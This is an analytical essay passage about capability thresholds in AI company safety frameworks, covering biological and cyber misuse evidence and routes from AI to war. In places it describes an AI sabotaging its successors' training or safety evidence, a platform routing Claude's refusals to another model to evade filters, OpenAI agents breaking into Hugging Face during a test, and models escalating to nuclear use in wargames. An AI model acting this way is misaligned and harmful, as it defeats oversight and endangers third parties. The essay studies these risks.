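The November rating comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI gave the model the same cyber and biological ratings as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic made its February finding under a policy that had a separate threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company rewrote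 the policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says it may make sense to add an earlier one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four large-scale risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sets no capability levels for these risks, and companies that sign the code must define their own tiers of risk for each one.

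### Why the AI research thresholds are higher

Most of the weapons and cyber thresholds require AI roughly as good as one specialist, while Anthropic and Karnofsky put the threshold for AI research at the point where AI could replace whole teams. The difference makes sense because one amateur with one good adviser might be enough to release a pathogen, while one more good AI researcher would change very little. Karnofsky and Anthropic worry about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so that every other danger arrives sooner and with less warning. OpenAI's High level for AI research is an exception, since it only requires AI to assist researchers.

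In July 2026 Anthropic considered how the AI research threshold would apply if AI did so much of the research that progress was far faster than it would otherwise have been, yet the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. It decided this would not count as a dramatic acceleration, so nobody could cross the threshold by doubling progress during a plateau. AI might still be able to replace every researcher without progress resuming, for example because of a chip shortage. The threshold is mainly a warning that a plateau may be about to end, or that one isn't coming.

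### A threshold that depends on access

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by the AI itself applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. Such a system might be able to carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The capability required is roughly Level 2, far below the level most people associate with an AI turning against its makers.

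The word "later" matters because Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where an AI could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A plateau would make this much less worrying, because the successors would be no more capable than the AI that tampered with them. It would reduce the danger less in the other setting Anthropic mentions, where governments rely on the AI. Anthropic's threshold is therefore weak evidence that Level 2 is enough for a takeover, but it shows that a company can consider moderately skilled AI dangerous because of where people use it.

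### Dangers that have no threshold

None of the companies' thresholds above concerns AI making war more likely; war comes up only as a possible result of something else. Karnofsky thinks that AI-assisted weapons programmes could raise the risk of military conflict, and that a race to automate AI research could turn violent. Anthropic includes weapons development and robotics among the fields where automated research could upset the balance of power. For now it tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to AI's current strengths.

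Seizure of power by a small group gets slightly more attention. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, companies have controls that would stop even their own chief executives from using it to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky worries that AI persuasion could make it easier to turn wealth into political power. But no company has defined how capable an AI would have to be to keep a dictator in office, and none has set any threshold for a gradual loss of human influence.

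OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks help explain the gaps. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* required each risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual loss of human influence is hard to measure and isn't instantaneous. It might eventually be irremediable, but a company testing one model before release could hardly detect that, because the loss depends on how many organisations hand over decisions and whether they can take them back.

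OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules on how people use its products. It has put some other dangers, including AI that copies itself and nuclear and radiological threats, into a separate research category. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, that category is for risks that are poorly understood or that nobody can yet test well. We can therefore infer very little from a missing threshold about how capable AI would have to be. The frameworks would look the same even if war required less capable AI than a biological attack.

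### Why a published threshold isn't a true minimum

The companies designed their thresholds to make sure that safeguards are ready before anyone needs them, which is a good reason to set a threshold below the capability that a catastrophe would require. The thresholds in the table therefore shouldn't be read as minimum capability levels, or as evidence that several routes are already open.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, before it had established what the model could do. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model had reached that level.

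OpenAI was even more cautious in its biological rating. It gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the model's scores with cut-offs based mostly on how well experts do. On one set of virology questions, the model scored 56% against a cut-off of 31%, which is about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. On another test, about know-how that experts seldom write down, it scored 63% against a cut-off of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct.

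With refusals counted this way, the model passed three of the four tests, though OpenAI suspects that two have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI therefore treated the model as High to be cautious, and said that further studies of novices in laboratories might change its mind. The rating shows that the company can't rule out a danger, but not that a novice with GPT-6 Astra could make a weapon.

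Companies have also decided that a threshold was set at the wrong level. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. In 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that only triggered further tests. It explained in the policy's list of changes that it had wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that the level it first considered did not justify the stronger safeguards.

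Karnofsky defends this approach. He thinks companies should make educated guesses and correct them, because a thorough analysis of every danger could take years, and AI capabilities might get ahead of the safeguards in that time. This is a sensible policy, but guesses that companies expect to revise are weak evidence that a plateau at a given level of capability would be safe.

Thresholds can be too high as well. Karnofsky says significant risks might appear with AI that is weaker or narrower than his tripwire for state hackers describes. His list has no tripwires for dangers that are easy to prevent, yet people sometimes neglect easy precautions. OpenAI had a serious incident in 2026 with models below its Critical level. During a cybersecurity test, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, was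 not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as one reason the company needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

The break-in shows that a company can't assume a model is harmless just because it hasn't crossed a threshold. But it was nowhere near a catastrophe, so it doesn't show that the Critical level is above the minimum capability needed to cause one.

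A single company's framework also doesn't cover dangers that arise from the industry as a whole. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Similarly, an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model with poor safeguards, from any company.

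## Misuse: weapons and cyberattacks

Misuse probably requires less capable AI than any other route that depends on the AI's skill, because a human attacker supplies the intent, the plan, the money and the physical labor. The AI only has to provide what the attacker lacks, which might be a few weeks of expert advice. It doesn't need goals of its own, and it doesn't have to run unsupervised for months or deceive its developers.

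The gap is different for weapons and hacking. Someone making a biological weapon has to handle living material, and for the most part current AI can only advise them. Hacking happens on computers, so AI can do much of the job itself.

### Five premises about biological weapons

The argument that AI could help someone start a pandemic rests on five premises:

- Some people want to kill on a huge scale.
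- A lack of expertise is the main thing stopping them.
- AI can take the place of the missing expert.
- They can obtain the materials and equipment.
- Public health defences fail to contain what they release.

All five have to hold for the same attacker.

Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people want to kill on a large scale, but nobody knows how many. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, notes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that cyberattacks are commonplace while attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons are very rare. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to commit these rarer attacks, or perhaps the people who want to can't. Better advice from AI would matter far more in the second case.

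Scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think that tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing and find hard to write down, is a weak barrier to misuse, although sceptics often point to it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together very different skills. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to carry out a documented procedure in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, but they think the simplest path to misuse doesn't require that skill.

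If they are right, a lack of expertise may not be what has kept the world safe. They cite an estimate that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and very few people with such training have ever attacked anyone with a pathogen. Few people seem to have both the training and the wish to use it for murder. AI could increase their number by giving some of the benefits of training to people who already have the wish.

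Barak points out that attackers must obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it, all without being caught. He also thinks biological weapons depend more on information than the other kinds do, since many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can hinder attackers by screening customers and orders. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model it has kept from the general public, could help an attacker get past such screening, and found that it couldn't do so reliably.

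Defences are the hardest part to judge. Governments can watch for new outbreaks, prepare vaccines they can adapt quickly, and stockpile protective equipment, all of which would help against natural pandemics too. They can also tell people to stay at home, as they did during COVID-19. But that pandemic still killed more than ten million people by most estimates of excess deaths, so nobody can assume these defences would be enough. Barak says he is less sure whether attack or defence has the advantage in biology than he is for cyberattacks.

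### Trials of novices with and without AI

Researchers have tested the premise that AI can replace the expert more than any other premise. In desk-based trials, AI helps novices a great deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with several leading models from mid-2025 as with the internet alone. With the models, they also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

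The 4.16 multiplier makes the novices sound more competent than they were. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that their accuracy rose from 5% to 17%. (The ratio of those two numbers is lower than 4.16 because Zhang and colleagues' figure comes from a statistical model.) The AI models also often did better alone than novices did using them, so many participants were not getting the best out of the models. People could learn to use the models better during a plateau, so uplift could keep growing after the models stopped improving.

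Two other sets of trials measured how much AI helped people write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that in such a trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus.

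The advantage nearly disappeared in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest such trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. They didn't handle a dangerous pathogen. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI.

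Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

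The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on finishing the core tasks, because so few people finished them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied all the materials and simplified some steps, so even a much higher success rate would not have shown that a novice could set up a laboratory and complete the whole project alone.

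### How much the age of the models matters

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND went through the notebooks and conversations of participants in the laboratory trial, and their findings cast doubt on the trial's apparent support for the tacit knowledge barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 participants with AI who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

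According to the reanalysis, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate at the practical stage was 12/29, or about 41%, rather than the 12/56, or 21%, implied by the original count. The higher figure may overestimate how often the others would have succeeded with the right pieces and method, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, much of the failure came from bad advice on a problem that required no laboratory work.

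Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The mid-2025 models were therefore not yet reliable Level 1 advisers for this work, even though they beat most experts on written tests. Later models are closer to that level, and a new trial might well find more uplift.

Results for newer models are still mixed. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recreating a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best procedure had two critical failures.

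Those plans were improving, but every one would have failed if someone had followed it exactly. Avoiding 14 of 18 fatal mistakes is no better than avoiding none, unless the person can find and correct the other four. An attacker might do that by trial and error, with AI helping to diagnose each failure. A trial that grades only the written plan can't measure how well this would work.

The AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, according to Transformer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of planning with a new model, but the trial involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant. The company is still running laboratory trials of more capable models.

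Real attackers would also differ from the people in these trials. They might work for longer than eight weeks, or already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. But attackers would have to find their own laboratory and keep their work secret. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the real effect.

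Most novices could not use the mid-2025 models in place of an expert in the laboratory. It is unclear whether they can use the late-2026 models that way, and a plateau at today's level would not show that these models are safe.

### From test scores to yearly risk

Even a precise measure of uplift would not show how likely an epidemic is, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

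Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that score until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The yearly risk would remain after a plateau. If it stayed at 1.5%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%. At 0.3%, it would be about 3%.

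There is a good reason to doubt the 1.5%, though. Later in 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, the institute put a similar question to a different group of 77 forecasters and experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the group's median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. The new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The estimate was still no higher than the first group's baseline, although the condition that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold had been met.

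Laboratory results had a modest effect on the estimates. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish Active Site's core tasks, but only 5.2% did. After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. So they saw laboratory skill as relevant, but expected other obstacles to stop most attacks.

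Neither survey measured the chance of a catastrophe as defined here. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a hundredth the size of one that kills ten million, and Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases. The chance that a malicious person with AI kills ten million people must be lower than the surveys' figures, perhaps much lower.

In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and made their safeguards hard to bypass, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

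A plateau would weaken the part of that protection that depends on AI companies. The best downloadable models are now some months behind the best closed ones. If the closed models stopped improving, the downloadable ones would probably catch up, and an attacker could then use a top model without working safeguards. Barak already regards companies' refusals to answer dangerous questions as a way to "buy time" for other defences. DNA screening and vaccines would still work if every model were freely available.

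### Known weapons and worse ones

AI could help a novice make a known weapon just by giving good advice about published science, because the novice lacks what ordinary experts know. A state already employs experts, so to help it make a more dangerous weapon, AI would have to make them much faster or give them ideas they wouldn't have had.

State involvement was more prominent when Anthropic looked at who was using its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Several had links to state programmes. Anthropic withheld their names and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

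In one case, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had built a system that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

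In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company judged that the help those models gave was mostly clerical.

The filters did not block the work in the other three cases. One customer of an illicit reseller had Claude write an entire grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour, and two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, whereas these projects had plausible medical uses.

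The cases show that scientists in state-linked programmes want this help and can often get it, but not that AI has brought anyone close to a weapon. Anthropic says they aren't evidence of an imminent threat. The company could rule out that its 2025 models gave sophisticated users meaningful help, but it doesn't think the evidence is clear enough to rule this out for its newest models.

The best direct tests suggest that AI still adds little originality. Anthropic asked over a dozen specialists to try to plan a high-casualty attack with Mythos Preview. The median specialist rated its help at 2 out of 4, meaning it saved meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The specialists found it good at summarising research across fields but poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic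 later concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the specialised expertise needed for a new weapon either.

Specialised programs might supply some of the originality that language models lack. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that a Stanford team used another kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus unlike anything in nature. Biological design tools might therefore keep improving even if general-purpose models plateau.

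Some states could make terrible weapons without AI. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers. According to a policy analysis reported in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state. Deterrence wouldn't prevent research that makes viruses more dangerous from accidentally causing a pandemic, however.

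Either a novice or a state could cause a catastrophe with a pathogen that spreads well between people. A toxin or another weapon that doesn't spread would be much less likely to kill ten million people. A state with a worse pathogen could cause far more deaths than a novice with a known one, but RAND's analysis suggests that even the state's attack would probably leave survivors. Neither attack would lead directly to a permanent loss of human control. A pandemic might help someone seize power, but they would still have to succeed at the other steps.

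### Cyberattacks and the race to fix flaws

Criminals and spies already use AI to do work that once took a skilled team. In one case Anthropic describes, an affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. A Russian espionage operation used AI to check whether security products were detecting its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic found no such attacks that used its strongest class of models, so serious cybercrime requires less capability than the most advanced current models have.

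How much damage an attacker with a given AI can do depends on how many flaws defenders have left unfixed. A flaw is dangerous from the time attackers can use it until its owners install a fix. If attackers find it on day *A*, defenders find it on day *D*, and the fix takes another *R* days to reach the affected computers, attackers can use it for

*D* + *R* − *A* days,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. Some invented numbers show how AI could make things worse even if it helped both sides equally.

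| | Attackers find the flaw | Defenders find the flaw | Time to install the fix | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 120 | Day 100 | 60 days | 40 days |
| AI makes both sides find flaws ten times as fast | Day 12 | Day 10 | 60 days | 58 days |
| AI makes fixing ten times as fast too | Day 12 | Day 10 | 6 days | 4 days |

When AI speeds up only the search for flaws and fixes arrive as slowly as before, defenders lose most of their 20-day head start. Releasing a fix can even help attackers, who study it to find the flaw and then break into computers before their owners install the fix.

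Barak notes that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos drew much attention to cybersecurity. When Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, it rated their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any models it had released. Stronger models can help attackers or defenders, so the danger depends on who uses them first and how quickly owners of vulnerable systems install fixes.

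In one break-in that Anthropic describes, attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Other criminals already use AI to scan the internet more quickly for unpatched computers.

Barak points out that organisations such as hospitals and city halls often can't afford full-time security staff to install every fix, let alone watch their networks around the clock. Developers also have little incentive to find flaws early, because a flaw costs them nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost.

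### Whether defence gains more

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. Companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features bring in more money. If AI makes programming almost free, they no longer have to choose between security and new features. AI could eventually prove mathematically that important programs don't have certain kinds of flaws. It could also do the work of a round-the-clock security staff for a small business or a charity, installing fixes and watching for intruders.

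He also argues more generally that if more computing power means more intelligence, and responsible organisations have far more computing power than criminals do, they should be able to find weaknesses first. This depends on their using the advantage well, and it is less reassuring if the attacker is a powerful state.

The main difficulty for this argument is slow patching. A fix doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it. Barak recognises this and hopes that AI agents will install fixes, but the hospital must first obtain such agents and trust them with its systems. He also accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders. Attackers have already automated some of their upkeep, as the Russian case shows, and Anthropic thinks capable attackers could, at least in theory, get around new defences faster than defenders can build them.

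Barak is probably right about well-run organisations in the long run, but the transition could be dangerous for everyone else. A lasting plateau in AI's ability to find flaws would help defenders, because they could fix the flaws it can find and check new software before releasing it. Old equipment that nobody maintains would stay vulnerable, but there would be fewer new flaws to find. People can't fix the human immune system in the same way, though they can develop vaccines.

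Cyberattacks are also less likely than pathogens to kill ten million people. Malicious software can spread by itself, as NotPetya did, but engineers can disconnect machines and restore them from backups. To kill that many people directly, an attack would probably have to cut off power, water or medical care across several countries and prevent repairs for weeks or months. None of Anthropic's cases came close to this, even though some victims were large organisations. A smaller attack could still contribute to a catastrophe if a government mistook it for the start of a war.

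### Where misuse falls on the ladder

The table gives the lowest capability level at which AI could plausibly be decisive for each kind of misuse. These levels are judgements based on the evidence above and assume that safeguards fail.

| | Catastrophe | Permanent loss of human control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a known pathogen | Level 1, with materials and weak public health defences | Only by helping another route | Implausible at any level |
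| State with a worse pathogen | Possible without AI; substantial uplift from Level 2 | Only by helping another route | Level 5, if at all |
| Cyberattack | Level 3, or Level 2 with many copies and very slow patching | Only by helping another route | Implausible by itself |

The Level 1 entry is the most important for the plateau objection and the least certain. This route requires advice as reliable as a good expert's throughout a long project, which the models of mid-2025 couldn't give. If the models of late 2026 can, it is already too late for a plateau to close this route, and safety depends on the scarcity of attackers, control of materials and public health defences. If they can't, they still fall short in reliability and practical troubleshooting, and AI could improve enough at both while still far below Level 5.

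## War between states

Misuse requires AI that is good at something, but war can require less, because governments act on what they believe about AI, including AI that nobody has built yet. The weapons already exist, and as Sotala's remark about nuclear authority implied, a war could kill ten million people with no help from AI. The question is therefore which kinds of AI would make such a war noticeably more likely.

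AI could lead to war between states in four ways. A government might attack a rival to stop it from building a dominant AI. Leaders in a crisis might trust bad advice from an AI, or let it act for them. AI might help a state find the submarines and mobile missiles that its rival would need to retaliate. And AI might invent weapons that leave one state far stronger than the rest. These routes require such different capabilities that a single minimum level of capability for "war" would mean very little.

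### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right stabilising measures could turn the urge to sabotage into a system of deterrence.

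A state could attack a rival because it fears the rival's AI, even if that fear is mistaken. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. But they think other governments might still fear that it would, and might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid losing their sovereignty. They say these governments could be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy them.

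A simple calculation shows how those doubts matter. Let *p* be the chance that all three fears are justified, *L* the loss if they are, *s* the share of that loss an attack would prevent, and *C* the cost of attacking, including the risk of retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a government puts the three chances at 80%, 70% and 70%, each given the ones before it, so that *p* is about 39%. If *L* is 100, *s* is 0.5 and *C* is 15, the attack prevents an expected loss of 19.6, which is more than *C*, so it looks worthwhile. The formula doesn't include how capable AI is today, so present systems matter only as evidence about future ones.

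Analysts disagree about how likely such an attack is. A RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to Clark's (2025) summary in *Import AI 430*, the study found the probability highest if leaders expect human-level AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Patell and Guest place the RAND study at the low end of published opinion on the likelihood of preventive war, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

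Most critics of MAIM doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that AI development lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. It has no clear red lines, outsiders can see little of it, and a victim of sabotage may not know whom to blame. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

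These objections weaken the case that MAIM would keep the peace more than they weaken the fear that a war might start this way. A government that can't tell how far a rival's AI has advanced might hold back, but it might also attack because of a false report.

The first attack, such as a cyberattack that ruins a training run, would probably kill few people. The war would have to escalate, most likely to nuclear weapons, to become a catastrophe that killed ten million. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to an arms race, accepts that deterrence threatens military escalation. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left to deter them. This is a problem for the RAND study's suggestion, reported by Clark, that countries disperse and harden their data centres. Hardening makes an attack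 more difficult and so less tempting, but an attacker who went ahead anyway might have to use missiles.

### Whether a plateau would calm the fear

A plateau would remove the main motive for a preventive attack if leaders noticed it and expected it to last. If the government in the example came to think the rival had a 30% chance of being on track, rather than 70%, the attack would prevent an expected loss of only 8.4, well below the 15 the government would lose by attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the dangerous race to the expectation that the first state to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Leaders would find that hard to keep believing if the best systems had stayed the same for years.

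But leaders may not trust signs that a rival's progress has plateaued. Companies could stop releasing better models while a secret government project carried on, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify a war. However, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China, at least, could follow work inside American projects, because American security probably isn't good enough to prevent it. If so, China would probably notice an American plateau.

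IAPS also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will scale up to superintelligence. Chinese fear of American AI could therefore stay low even while progress continues. But fear can also arise before the technology justifies it. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo by treating Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although the program could only play the board game Go.

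The risk of war also depends on when AI plateaus. The RAND study found that states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. If AI stalled just after one country reached Level 3, its rivals would have time to catch up, and the leader might be tempted to attack while it was still ahead. A plateau at today's level would be less likely to lead to war because it would create no such monopoly.

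### Trusted advice in a crisis

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three RAND workshops with specialists in nuclear security and AI. They thought a country was unlikely to give an AI direct control of its launchers, but an AI could still influence the decision to fire by advising the people who make it. Once AI could beat people at military exercises, commanders might rate its suggestions as highly as those of human advisers.

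That trust could be a mistake. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so no AI can learn from real examples of one. An enemy would also have strong reasons to fool the AI, and could do so by hacking it, corrupting its training data, or moving forces in a deceptive pattern. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who launches first, convinced that the other side's AI will class the incoming missiles as harmless.

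For bad advice to cause a catastrophe, the AI must misread the situation, the people in charge must believe it, and they must act before anyone discovers the error. The other side's response must then lead to a much larger war. In 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, but the Soviet Union did not retaliate. Soviet leaders had also considered a system that would launch missiles automatically if it lost contact with them. They reportedly chose one that kept a human in the loop, which suggests that even frightened governments are reluctant to hand the launch decision entirely to a machine.

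An AI could contribute to a war between states without being very capable, as long as people trust it enough to act on its warnings. A mediocre system can be more dangerous than a very bad or a very good one. In the invented example below, people become more willing to act on an AI's warnings as its false alarms become rarer.

| Chance that the AI raises a false alarm in a crisis | Chance that leaders act on it | Chance of a mistaken attack |
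|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.0009% |

The danger is greatest when AI is good enough that people believe it but still makes many mistakes. Geist and Lohn report that workshop participants similarly expected the most risk immediately after AI first made a new capability possible, and thought AI would eventually make fewer errors than the people it replaced. A more reliable warning system could then make war less likely.

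### Wargames between language models

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave as leaders in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

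On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model could see the other's choice before making its own. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened.

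In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Threats didn't work well, since opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. A model's move reached that level three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's move beyond the level it had chosen. Claude never chose all-out war.

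The rules help explain why the models were so aggressive. The side that took the more violent action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. Payne described one of the leaders to the models as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios included the warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne also chose the accident rate. These results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

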